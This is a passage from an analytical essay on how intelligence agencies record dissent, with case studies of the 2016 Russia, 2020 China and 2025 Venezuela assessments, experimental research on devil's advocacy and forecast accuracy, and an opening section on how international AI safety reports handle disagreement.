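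The invented dispute over Ruritania's chemical plant illustrates all three. If the director cuts INR's pesticide theory from the estimate, the president will think the agencies agree. If a president who wants to avoid a war publicises INR's view but not the other agencies' reasons for rejecting it, voters will think that view is stronger than it is. This is close to capture, the charge critics made against Team B. If the CIA withdraws from the estimate and sends the president its own paper, INR keeps its right to dissent but has no joint judgment to dissent from, and nobody makes the two agencies compare their photographs.

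### The split over Putin's aims in 2016

On 6 December 2016, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election, President Obama told James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, to review what the agencies knew about Russian interference. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) finished the most secret version of their assessment on 30 December, and a shorter public version followed in January. All three had high confidence that President Vladimir Putin had wanted to undermine faith in American democracy and to damage Hillary Clinton, Trump's opponent. The CIA and the FBI also had high confidence that he had "aspired" to help Trump win, but the NSA had moderate confidence.

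In May 2025 John Ratcliffe, Trump's new CIA director, ordered a review of the assessment. Stars and Stripes (2025) called it his latest effort to challenge how the agencies had handled the Russia investigation, which he had attacked as a congressman. But the CIA's own analysts wrote the resulting *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025), and some of their findings contradict Ratcliffe's public account of it.

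The first draft had combined Putin's three aims in one judgment. At the only coordination meeting, on 19 December, the NSA and a few others objected that the claim about the third aim had few sources and no corroboration, and that another explanation was possible. The drafters made it a separate judgment so that the NSA could give it a lower confidence rating. The reviewers thought the NSA was right, because high confidence requires several good sources and the drafters had emphasised a single secret CIA report. A key clause in that report was so ambiguous that, according to one officer, "five people read it five ways". The reviewers checked the raw intelligence and found that the drafters' reading fit it best.

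Without that report, the judgment depended mainly on the public behaviour of Russian officials and state media, and on the argument that in a two-person race anything that hurt Clinton helped Trump. The argument is sensible but inconclusive, because a leader who expected Clinton to win might have attacked her to weaken her as president. The agencies thought this was also one of Putin's purposes. The drafters left out some credible reports that Putin was more ambivalent about who won.

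### Objections inside and outside the CIA

Readers saw the NSA's doubt but not the objections from within the CIA. FBI leaders would take part only if the paper used the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified reports about Trump and Russia. The drafters and several senior CIA managers strongly opposed using it. The CIA's head of analysis warned John Brennan, then the agency's director, that including the dossier in any form risked "the credibility of the entire paper". Brennan overruled them, and the agency heads put a two-page summary in an annex, with a disclaimer that they had not used it to reach their conclusions. However, the main text cited the annex in support of the judgment that Putin wanted Trump to win.

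On 30 December the two heads of the CIA's Russia centre asked Brennan to remove that judgment, arguing that it was weakly supported and unnecessary, but it stayed in. Like Samuel Adams in 1967 and Brian Jones in 2002, they had no right to record their own dissent.

Brennan and the other agency heads also excluded the Defense Intelligence Agency and INR, the most frequent dissenter. The National Intelligence Council, which normally runs joint assessments, saw the final draft only hours before publication. Brennan acknowledged that the council would have a right to differ, but wrote, "I very much hope that doesn't happen." The paper showed which agencies had signed it but did not include the views of those left out, and nobody knows whether INR would have objected.

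The CIA's authors had less than a week to write the draft and less than two days to coordinate it. On 22 December Mike Rogers, the NSA's director, complained that his staff had not had enough time or access to be sure of their judgments. Clapper replied that "more time is not negotiable". Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, released the emails in August 2025. In ODNI's *DNI Clapper to NSA Director Rogers* (2025), she called them proof that Clapper had suppressed Rogers's concerns and that the assessment was "manufactured". The emails show that Clapper put the deadline ahead of a proper review, but the NSA still recorded its lower confidence, so he did not suppress its dissent.

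Ratcliffe wrote that Obama's officials had "manipulated intelligence and silenced career professionals", according to The Japan Times. His own reviewers had found the overall assessment "defensible" and praised most of its sourcing. They reported that the officers who drafted it consistently denied feeling pressure to reach particular conclusions. In July 2025 Gabbard released an older report in which Republican staff of the House Intelligence Committee attacked the same judgment about Putin and alleged that Brennan had overridden his officers' objections.

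Wiggins (2025) reports that the assessment's principal author, now retired, denied any interference from above on the Russia findings and called the review political. Clapper and Brennan also denied wrongdoing, according to The Dallas Express. The political scientist Brian Taylor objected that the review did not address the underlying evidence (Maxwell School, *Taylor Talks to AP About CIA Report*, 2025). That goes slightly too far, since the reviewers had checked the most important report, but what they found supported the drafters' reading. The review is therefore good evidence that Brennan overruled objections and that one confidence level was too high, but it gives little reason to think the judgment about Putin was false.

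### The minority view on China in 2020

Four years later, the agencies disagreed about whether China had tried to influence the election that Trump lost. The National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021) is the declassified version of an assessment that went to Trump and Congress on 7 January 2021. It includes a "Minority View" by the national intelligence officer for cyber, the council's senior specialist in that field.

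| Question | Majority | Officer for cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Did China interfere with voting systems? | No | No sign of it |
| Did China try to influence the election? | Considered it but did not | Took at least some steps against Trump |
| By what means? | None | Mainly social media and official statements |
| What did Beijing want? | Stable relations; neither result was worth the risk | Trump's defeat, without provoking a backlash |
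| Confidence | High | Moderate |

The dissent appeared in the main text as a full alternative view, with its reasons, and the key judgments also mentioned it. The officer who dissented had supervised the assessment. He gave more weight than his colleagues to signs that Beijing preferred Joe Biden, and to activity in the summer of 2020.

Part of the dispute was about definitions. The agencies defined election influence as any effort intended to affect an election "directly or indirectly", but the majority denied only that China had made efforts intended to change the outcome. If China had criticised Trump's policies mainly to defend its own interests, but also hoping to reduce his vote, both sides could have been right by their own standards.

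Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, sided with the minority. In December 2020 he considered withholding his certification of the report because he wanted more emphasis on China, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Spy Chief Stirs Dispute Over China Election-Meddling Views* (2020). In a letter the following January he rejected the majority view, writing that he saw all of the government's most sensitive intelligence on China, as the Washington Examiner's *Minority view in intelligence assessment argues China meddled in 2020* reports. He also complained that the assessment made the officer for cyber look like the only analyst who held the minority view, according to The Washington Times (2021).

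A director who disagrees with his analysts may be right, as John McCone was about Soviet missiles in Cuba. But Paul Pillar, a former CIA officer, argues in The National Interest's *Depoliticizing Intelligence* that Ratcliffe emphasized China, with little evidence, to play down Russia's efforts on Trump's behalf. The officer for cyber may have been sincere in his dissent, even if Ratcliffe wanted it for other reasons.

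### The ombudsman's two-sided finding

The Senate Intelligence Committee asked Barry Zulauf, the analytic ombudsman, to look into politicisation. He replied on 6 January 2021 that there had been politicisation from above and from below.

He found that Russia and China specialists differed in how they used the terms "influence" and "interference" and in the confidence levels they attached to them. Policymakers therefore received more frequent and more confident warnings about one country than about the other, even where they thought the activities were similar. He considered this difference unintentional. But some China analysts seemed reluctant to put their work forward because they disagreed with Trump's policies and did not want their intelligence used to support them.

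Russia analysts had the opposite complaint, that managers delayed or softened their work because it was unwelcome. Richard Grenell, the acting director before Ratcliffe, held up one paper for weeks in the spring of 2020, and someone made edits to it that looked political to Zulauf. Zulauf had not interviewed Grenell or his former staff.

He also found that CIA managers who disliked alternative views on China had tried to suppress them. In October 2020, two national intelligence officers set out such views in a memorandum. CIA managers pressed some of the officers' colleagues to withdraw their support for it, including people on loan from the CIA who would eventually have to return there. The council published the memorandum anyway. A director who agreed with this minority view had also promoted it.

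Zulauf asked the office that scores papers against the analytic standards to check those published between January and October 2020. Its evaluators found no politicisation, but they were reading finished texts, and the disputes were about what managers had delayed, cut or changed before publication.

The argument over the 2020 election continued into 2026. In March, AllSides' *US intel hid Chinese 2020 election meddling from Trump* (2026) carried an account of previously unreported comments from Zulauf's inquiry, including a description of Trump as "that vulgarian in the Oval Office". Its headline presented a plot to hide Chinese meddling from Trump, although he had received the minority view in January 2021. In July, the House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) objected to a reported White House effort to declassify intelligence on the election, calling the effort a partisan attempt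 to validate conspiracy theories.

### The rewriting of the Venezuela memorandum

In late January 2025 Stephen Miller, Trump's deputy chief of staff, asked for a joint assessment of Tren de Aragua, a gang that began in a Venezuelan prison. The National Intelligence Council replied on 26 February that the Venezuelan government did not control the gang. On 15 March Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, under which a president can deport citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it. He claimed that the gang was acting at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government.

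*The New York Times* disclosed the February assessment five days later. Savage, Barnes and Haberman reported in the same newspaper that Joe Kent, Gabbard's chief of staff, then told Michael Collins, the council's acting head, to "rethink" the assessment and produce a version that reflected "basic common sense". On 3 April Kent wrote in an email that some rewriting was needed "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS". The reporters relied on people briefed on the emails, and Gabbard's office called their story "false and fabricated".

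The second version, National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (2025), is dated 7 April. Collins had accepted some of Kent's edits, but the main judgment survived.

| | Does the government direct the gang in the United States? | Do officials help it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's proclamation | Yes | The gang works with the government |
| Most agencies | No, and it probably has no policy of cooperating with it | Some may, for money |
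| FBI | Agreed with the majority | Some help members migrate and use them as proxies |

The FBI relied on the statements of seven detained migrants and rated its confidence as "medium", according to Latin Times. Most agencies thought detainees might lie in the hope of lighter punishment. They also argued that if Maduro's government had been directing the gang, they would have detected messages and payments between the two. The Army had reasoned similarly in 1960 about the failure to find Soviet missile sites.

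An official in Gabbard's office replied that the FBI knew the gang best from its investigations inside the United States, and that the other agencies had devoted few resources to it before Trump took office, according to the FactCheck.org article *Intelligence Memo Undercuts Trump’s Immigration Argument*. The point about resources is fair, because finding nothing means less if few people were looking, but it does not make the detainees more reliable.

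### Kent's reasons and the use of the FBI's view

CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, by the former CIA analyst Emily Harding, gives an innocent explanation for the request and a political one. Policymakers often ask analysts to revisit a judgment, and Kent may have wanted them to consider new interviews with migrants. His defenders told the *Times* that he wanted to show more of what the agencies knew. But the FBI had already dissented in February, so its basic argument was not new, and Kent's stated reason was to protect Gabbard and Trump. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the request "a blatant attempt to politicize national security" in his office's *Senate Intel Vice Chairman on Trump Administration Attempt to Politicize Intelligence* (2025).

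Harding thinks the FBI's dissent reflects agencies' ordinary tendency to overvalue intelligence they collect themselves. The Miami Herald's *Venezuela weaponized Tren de Aragua gang to hurt the U.S* reports that the bureau had set out its view in a January memorandum, two months before Trump's proclamation. It is therefore unlikely that anyone invented the dissent to defend the proclamation.

Officials did promote it for that purpose. In a statement quoted in RealClearWorld's *U.S. Intel* (2025), Gabbard said that her office "fully supports the assessment" that the gang was acting with the Maduro government's support. She did not mention that most agencies disagreed, and she accused leakers of twisting the intelligence. *Venezuelan government uses Tren de Aragua as proxies* (Singman, 2025) reports that on 23 April a senior official gave Fox News unclassified parts of the FBI's assessment.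 Six days later Trump told a crowd that the FBI had found that a foreign regime had "sent" the gangs. The FBI had claimed that some Venezuelan officials had probably helped gang members to migrate.

The government released the joint memorandum on 5 May, after a press freedom group requested it. For about two weeks before that, the administration had publicised the dissent while the majority's text remained secret, although the press had reported the majority's conclusion. By 6 May three federal judges had ruled against Trump's use of the Act. The first, a Trump appointee, based his ruling on the meaning of the law, so he did not decide who was right about the gang.

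Gabbard removed Collins and his deputy that month. An intelligence official later told Reuters they were removed because they had created a "toxic work environment", documented in a staff survey, and had a history of politicising intelligence. The official offered no evidence, according to Geo News (2026). Harding found it "extremely difficult to believe" that two officers with decades of service had politicised intelligence. Kent had reportedly been pleased with the April text and had ordered its declassification himself, which makes it less clear that Gabbard dismissed them for writing it. Whatever her motive, their successors knew that the two people responsible for an embarrassing judgment had lost their jobs soon after it became public.

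### The CIA's withdrawal from joint assessments

Relations between Gabbard's office and the CIA worsened during 2025. Gabbard took tighter control of the president's daily brief, which the CIA had long led, and set up a task force to root out alleged politicisation. CIA officials thought the task force was reckless with secrets, while her staff accused the CIA of withholding files. In August she revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials, exposing an undercover CIA officer.

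That year the CIA stopped co-writing the council's assessments. Reuters reported this in June 2026 and again on 3 November, the date given in The Jerusalem Post's *US intelligence sharing on Iran, global threats slowing down under Donald Trump*. The council had relied heavily on CIA analysts for subjects such as Iran and Russia, and it had also lost some of its own staff. American forces had been fighting Iran since February 2026, but The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’* cites five current and former officials as saying that none of the council's assessments had focused on the war.

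Officials disputed these reports. A CIA spokeswoman said the agency "participates fully" in providing assessments through the daily brief and the council. That may be compatible with the reports, because the agency still shared intelligence with the council and worked with it on some papers. Gabbard's former office said the number of assessments was close to "historic trendlines", but two people told Reuters that production had slowed, and outsiders cannot check the number because the papers are secret. Even a normal number of papers would not make up for the lack of one on the war.

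Separate assessments can reveal a disagreement that a joint text might hide, as Australia's did over Iraq in 2002. But ministers benefit only if somebody compares the papers. Morgan Muir, a former deputy director of national intelligence, told Reuters that officials could now "pick their own lily pad to listen to". The legal protection for alternative views does not help if the agencies do not write a joint estimate. If INR disagrees with a CIA paper about Iran, it can write its own, but it cannot make the CIA print the objection beside the judgment it disputes.

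Some cooperation had resumed by November 2026. Gabbard had left in June, and Jay Clayton, who became director in August, restarted the election-threat briefings to Congress that her office had stopped in 2025. A US official said that Clayton valued the council, but the CIA had not returned to co-writing the council's assessments.

When an analyst decides not to write a paper, other officials have nothing to dispute. Two former officials and one serving official told Reuters that some analysts were avoiding conclusions at odds with the White House's views for fear of retaliation. The officials did not say which subjects those conclusions concerned. Curlee (2026), a former CIA analyst who lost her own post at the National Security Council in 2025, argues in *What They Want to Hear* that dismissals and lost clearances are teaching intelligence officers to stay silent.

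In the CIA ombudsman's annual survey, the number of employees worried about political influence on analysis has risen significantly since Trump's return, according to a report by Shane Harris of *The Atlantic* quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026). Harris relied on people familiar with the unpublished results and did not know how many employees had responded. Worried employees may be more likely to fill in a voluntary survey, but that was presumably true in earlier years too, so the increase is some evidence of a change. Respondents reported concern and pressure, so the survey cannot show how often analysts softened or dropped a judgment.

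## Whether formal dissent improves accuracy or spreads blame

Historical cases cannot show whether recorded dissent makes estimates more accurate, because nobody knows what the same agencies would have written without it. Psychologists can make that comparison in a laboratory by giving many groups the same problem and introducing disagreement into only some of them. Other researchers have checked real intelligence forecasts against events. Critics of footnotes also object that recording a disagreement mainly protects officials from blame.

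### Devil's advocates in business experiments

Much of the early evidence comes from management research. In a typical experiment, small groups recommend a strategy for a company described in a case study. Some groups talk until they agree, while in others a devil's advocate attacks the proposed plan. In a related method, dialectical inquiry, the critic must also offer a rival plan. Judges then grade the recommendations.

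In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found that groups of business students using either method produced better recommendations than groups seeking consensus. The consensus groups were happier working together and more willing to accept their decisions. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, looked for the reason and found that groups with a built-in critic did significantly better than their average member had done, while consensus groups did not.

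Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) repeated the comparison with middle managers in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy again outperformed consensus. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), which used a business game with students and experienced managers, dialectical inquiry left companies in a better long-term position than devil's advocacy or consensus.

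In 1990 Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. But most of these experiments measured how good a plan looked to a judge, not whether it would have worked. A devil's advocate also makes a group spend time listing and defending its assumptions. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) pointed out in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* that this added structure, rather than the disagreement, might explain the improvement.

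De Dreu and Weingart pooled studies of teams at work and found that teams with more disagreement about their tasks tended to perform worse. But poor performance could be causing the disagreement, since a failing team has more to argue about.

### Sincere and assigned dissent

The managers who opposed a permanent devil's advocate in 1974 doubted the value of a critic known to be playing a role. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested a similar idea. In one study, people who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of new reasons for the view they already held. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) later compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one who participants knew privately agreed with the assigned argument, one who they knew disagreed with it, and one whose private view they did not know.

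The sincere and assigned dissenters made identical arguments, according to Nemeth's own account in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Sincere dissent still led participants to produce more and better solutions than any kind of advocate. Even an advocate who believed the argument was less effective, apparently because everyone knew the experimenters had assigned it. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that people cannot properly argue with someone who is pretending.

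Her experiment measured ideas, but an intelligence agency can have many good ideas about a foreign government and still choose the wrong one. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied whether people look for evidence against their own opinion, which is closer to an analyst's work. They put 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies into groups of three. Some groups agreed from the start and others contained a real minority, and some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. A real minority did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from seeking only supporting information, partly by making members less confident.

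Nemeth's results are compatible with Schwenk's. Schwenk compared an assigned critic with no critic, while Nemeth compared an assigned critic with a sincere one, so an assigned critic may be better than none but worse than a sincere one. An agency that wants sincere dissent has to find people who already disagree, and the risk, as with Team B, is that whoever selects them also determines the conclusion.

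Software can also play devil's advocate. In 2024 Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues had a language model argue against an AI system's recommendation while groups of people decided whether to follow it. The objections could help the groups judge when to rely on the recommendation. A program can object to every paper without losing colleagues' goodwill, but readers know that someone told it to object. The same knowledge seems to have made Nemeth's human advocates less effective.

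### Groups that each hold part of the evidence

Intelligence agencies often hold different information about the same question. Psychologists reproduce this situation with a "hidden profile", a problem in which the facts everyone shares favour a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling what each member alone knows.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Each candidate had ten attributes. The best candidate had seven good and three bad, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But the researchers showed each student only six attributes per candidate, selected so that the student saw three good and three bad for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each of the others. The researchers formed the groups using preferences the students stated before they met, so any disagreement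 was sincere.

| Members' opinions before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All had the full files | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement helped even when nobody had the right answer, because it made people talk more. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available facts. Groups that agreed talked for about 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. The members of one group that agreed named their favourites, found they had all chosen the same person, and stopped without mentioning any facts. A single dissenter helped about as much as a three-way split.

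The experiment also gives reason not to expect too much from dissent. About three-quarters of the groups that disagreed but had no correct member still chose badly, and over a third of those with a correct member changed that person's mind or overruled them. The gap between 7% and 26% is only just statistically significant, since chance alone would produce one that large about 4% of the time. In the first experiment of this kind, in 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus found no benefit, with divided groups succeeding 12% of the time and united groups 24%. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues attribute this partly to the earlier design, which did not reliably produce the intended disagreement.

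### Testing a method on British analysts

An agency can teach every analyst to examine the alternatives instead of relying on a dissenter. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed the best-known method for this, the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then scores each item against each hypothesis from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst counts only the negative scores and chooses the hypothesis with the fewest points against it.

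*Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example of how the method can go wrong. One hypothesis scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 on five pieces of evidence, and another scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The method counts only the points against each hypothesis, so it prefers the second, which has one point against it instead of two but almost nothing in its favour.

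They tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had just learned it. The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a detained man came from. They were told how common each tribe was and how common twelve characteristics, such as being under 40 or speaking a particular language, were within it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, gives the correct answer. The figures in the table follow from the numbers the analysts received, if the characteristics are independent of one another within each tribe.

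| Tribe | Share of the population | Probability if all tribes were equally common | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% |

An analyst who considered only the man's characteristics would have named the Acanda, but so few people were Acanda that the man probably was not one. Heuer's table has no entry for how common each tribe is. The trained analysts were better at recognising which characteristics were informative but less likely than the others to use the population figures, and their final probabilities were slightly less accurate.

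In that test, 80% of the untrained analysts arranged the evidence in a similar table without being asked, so it did not cleanly compare using the method with not using it. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2023) then tested the method again, this time with evidence from sources of varying reliability. The method again gave its users no advantage.

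Simple arithmetic helped the British analysts far more. Many had given the four tribes probabilities that did not add up to 100%. When Mandel and colleagues corrected this and averaged several analysts' answers, the average error fell by 61%. An agency can do this only if it keeps the individual answers, which consensus drafting discards.

### From volunteers to intelligence agencies

Sincere disagreement probably helps analysts as well as students, since the managers and employees in several of these experiments behaved much as the students did, but the size of the benefit is probably different. The students choosing a pilot knew that one candidate was clearly the best and that their group had enough facts to identify him. They worked from memory, for a chance to win a music voucher, with people they might never meet again. Analysts can consult their files and spend weeks on a paper, but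 they have careers to protect and secrets they may not share with everyone in the discussion.

Pooling evidence helps only if the evidence contains the right answer. If analysts had discussed Curveball's reports for longer in 2002, they would not have learned that he had made up his story, though they might have noticed how much they were relying on him.

A more basic difference is that the dissenter in these laboratory experiments spoke before the group decided and could change its mind, while a footnote records a disagreement that survived the discussion, for a reader who was not there. The experiments are therefore good evidence for including dissenters in the discussion, but only indirect evidence that printing their views improves a president's decisions. The right to a footnote may improve even estimates that end up without one if it makes people argue harder beforehand, but it may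 do harm if it lets a tired chairman end the argument early.

### How accurate real forecasts are

The most thorough study of real intelligence forecasts comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts attached a number to each forecast in internal drafts, but not in the finished reports. Outside experts later judged whether each predicted event had happened.

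The Canadian analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074, where zero is perfect and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, so an 80% forecast of something that happens scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. The analysts' main fault was too little confidence, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Their forecasts would have been more accurate if they had written 90% wherever they wrote 75%.

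These impressive figures do not show that the unit would have foreseen a surprise attack. One of its forecasts was that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war within six months. An analyst can be right about hundreds of such questions and still miss the one war that happens. The main results also leave out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because they were too vague to judge whether they had come true, although the average score was still good with them included.

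*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) extended earlier work to 2,013 forecasts expressed in words such as "likely". After Mandel and Barnes converted the words to numbers, the forecasts were again very accurate and the analysts were again too cautious.

American agencies seldom publish numerical probabilities, so *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) had several readers guess the probability that each sentence implied. Experts who had not seen the forecasts judged what had happened. The ten documents tested included the key judgments of two American estimates, on Iraq and terrorism. Of 34 events that the readers put at about 80%, 28 (82%) happened. Most of the documents came from private firms, however, so the result is weak evidence about the accuracy of the estimates themselves.

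None of these studies scored dissents separately from the judgments they disputed, so they cannot show which are right more often. The Canadian forecasts were products of the whole office, shaped by managers and colleagues, and no longer showed any disagreement by the time the researchers saw them.

The same methods would work on footnotes. Suppose that most agencies put the chance of a coup at 80% and one dissenter puts it at 40%. If the coup happens, the majority scores 0.04 and the dissenter 0.36, where lower is better. If it does not, the majority scores 0.64 and the dissenter 0.16. A fair study would include every dissent, including the unremarkable ones, and would compare the two sides on the same questions. Agencies are more likely to disagree about hard questions, so majorities might score worse in estimates with footnotes than in those without, even if the dissenters were no more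 accurate.

### What a dissent is worth to a reader

Suppose a government knows that 20 of its 100 old estimates were wrong, and that an agency dissented from 60% of the wrong ones and 25% of the right ones. A reader could use these invented numbers to work out how much weight to give the agency's dissent, even without reading its argument.

| | Estimate wrong | Estimate right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
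| With a dissent | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Without a dissent | 8 | 60 | 68 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Before opening a new estimate, the reader should assume a 20% chance that it is wrong. If it contains a dissent, the chance is 12 in 32, or 37.5%. If it does not, the chance is 8 in 68, or about 12%. An estimate with a dissent is still more likely right than wrong, but its risk of error is nearly double the initial 20%. A minister who would postpone a military operation if the risk of error were above 30% should postpone one that relies on an estimate with a dissent.

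The dissent is informative because it is 2.4 times as common in wrong estimates as in right ones. If agencies dissented from 40% of each, the reader would put the chance of error at 20% with or without a dissent. Dissents from an office that must object to every paper are equally uninformative.

A lack of dissent is also less reassuring when the agencies that could have dissented are poorly informed. In the example, agencies miss 40% of the errors. If they all rely on the same false source, as they did over Iraq's mobile weapons plants, they may miss nearly all of them, and a unanimous estimate is then hardly more reliable than one with a footnote.

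### Why successful dissenters become famous

Governments set up inquiries after failures. If they investigated all twenty wrong estimates in the example and none of the eighty right ones, they would find twelve dissents, all from mistaken estimates, and miss the twenty dissents from correct ones. A historian who relied on the inquiries would conclude that dissenters were always worth heeding, although most of the dissents were false alarms.

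Even the twelve may look better than they were. An objection to a wrong estimate can also be wrong. In its footnotes, the Air Force argued that estimates of Soviet missiles were too low when they were already too high. Memory can also make dissenters seem more accurate than they were. Lehner and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which political experts remembered their forecasts as 10 to 15 percentage points closer to what happened than they had been. Much of what outsiders know about Samuel Adams and Richard Feynman comes from what each man said or wrote years later.

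Any list of well-documented cases, including those from the missile gap to Iraq, probably overstates how often dissenters are right, and nobody knows by how much. No commission has ever investigated an obscure footnote that turned out to be wrong. Some dissenters who were wrong are well known, such as Team B, which is famous because it was a political quarrel as well as a forecast.

### The charge that footnotes spread blame

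Critics of recorded dissent can grant everything the laboratory has found about disagreement and still object to printing it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An agency that dissents can point to its footnote if the estimate fails, and seldom suffers if the estimate succeeds.
2. The majority can point to the same footnote and say that its paper warned of the other possibility.
3. A policymaker with two official views to choose from can act on the more convenient one and say that intelligence supported it.
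4. After a failure, each of them can therefore blame another.
5. People who expect to escape blame take less care, so estimates get worse.

Footnotes do give the dissenter some protection, and if dissenting had no drawbacks, a prudent agency would do it constantly. Suppose agencies in the invented example began dissenting from 90% of wrong estimates and 80% of right ones. An estimate with a dissent would then have a 22% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% for all estimates, so readers would learn to ignore footnotes, including sincere ones.

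American agencies have found it hard to dissent, as both Kent and Carlin remembered. If dissent were an easy way to avoid blame, it would be hard to explain why Energy's representative stayed silent on Iraq's nuclear programme, since his department would have been one of the few proved right.

Whether a dissent protects the majority from blame depends on how the estimate is worded. If the majority writes that a coup "may" happen and prints a dissent saying that it may not, the estimate covers every outcome. The majority commits itself when it gives a probability such as 80%, and printing a dissent beside that figure does not make it more accurate.

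Formal dissent lets readers choose between views, as American officials did in 2025 when they publicised the FBI's view of a Venezuelan gang. An agreed text also leaves readers a choice, because they can decide for themselves what its cautious words mean. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that forecasts lose a substantial amount of accuracy when readers interpret terms such as "likely" for themselves. A legislator can at least ask an official why they followed a named minority, but has no named opposing view to cite when an official reads too much into a vague sentence.

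The final steps of the argument fail mainly because they compare footnotes with an ideal in which one author is responsible for every judgment. The usual alternative to footnotes is consensus drafting, which spreads blame further because every department signs and all are equally responsible. The critics would do better to recommend that a single agency write estimates alone and under its own name, but those estimates would lose the other agencies' evidence and objections.

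### A record for each agency

The best answer to the critics is that a named dissent can be checked. If the Energy Department and the CIA disagree about twenty technical questions, a future president can find out which was right more often, if someone has kept a record. An agency can then no longer use footnotes to protect itself without risk, because the record also includes its false alarms.

Under the Brier score, an agency minimizes its expected penalty by reporting whatever probability it believes. Suppose it privately thinks a coup has a 30% chance but writes 60%, so that nobody can accuse it of missing one. Its expected penalty is 0.3 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.7 × 0.6², or 0.30. If it had written 30%, the expected penalty would have been 0.21.

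An agency takes years to build a useful record. If it is right in 12 of 20 disputes, it may just be lucky, since coin tosses would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. They would get 60 or more right out of 100 only about 3% of the time. Most agencies do not dissent often enough to reach a hundred disputes quickly, and the questions vary so much that an agency's good record on centrifuges may be a poor guide to its accuracy on coups. Including agencies' ordinary forecasts would help.

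Few agencies keep such a record. Mandel and Irwin found that most intelligence organisations do not know how accurate their forecasts are, and recommended that they track accuracy and use numbers. Lehner and colleagues reported that many analysts they met thought measuring accuracy was either impossible or undesirable. Some of their objections are reasonable. For example, a government may prevent an event because analysts forecast it, which would make the forecast unfair to score. But this would affect the majority and the dissenter on the same question equally.

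There is some indirect evidence that forecasts improve when forecasters have to answer for them. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the Canadian analysts did well partly because they had to defend their judgments to sceptical managers and clients. Only 4 of the 40 breakthroughs that a technology magazine expected had reached $10 billion in sales, and *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* offers a lack of accountability as one reason for this poor record. But predicting a new industry ten years ahead is much harder than predicting whether a president will survive the year, so comparing the magazine with the analysts cannot isolate the effect of accountability.

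Accountability can also make forecasts too cautious. The Canadian analysts were most underconfident on the most important questions, as one would expect if they feared blame for a single conspicuous error. A long record could reduce that fear by helping managers see that a well-calibrated analyst who says 90% will be wrong one time in ten. Some fear would remain, because a government that has just failed to foresee a war is unlikely to excuse the error because the analyst's average record is good.

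## How AI assessments record disagreement, and which lessons carry over

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments asked for a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. The United Nations and the European Union have since set up expert panels, and AI companies assess the risks of their own products. They all have the old problem of producing one text from people who disagree, but their founding rules for handling dissent differ greatly.

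### The International AI Safety Report

The report that the Bletchley governments commissioned appeared in an interim version in May 2024, then in full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, has chaired all three. The founding rules, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gave the chair the final decision on wording. An advisory panel of experts, nominated mainly by governments, commented on drafts. If the panel could not agree, members who disagreed with the chair's decision could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

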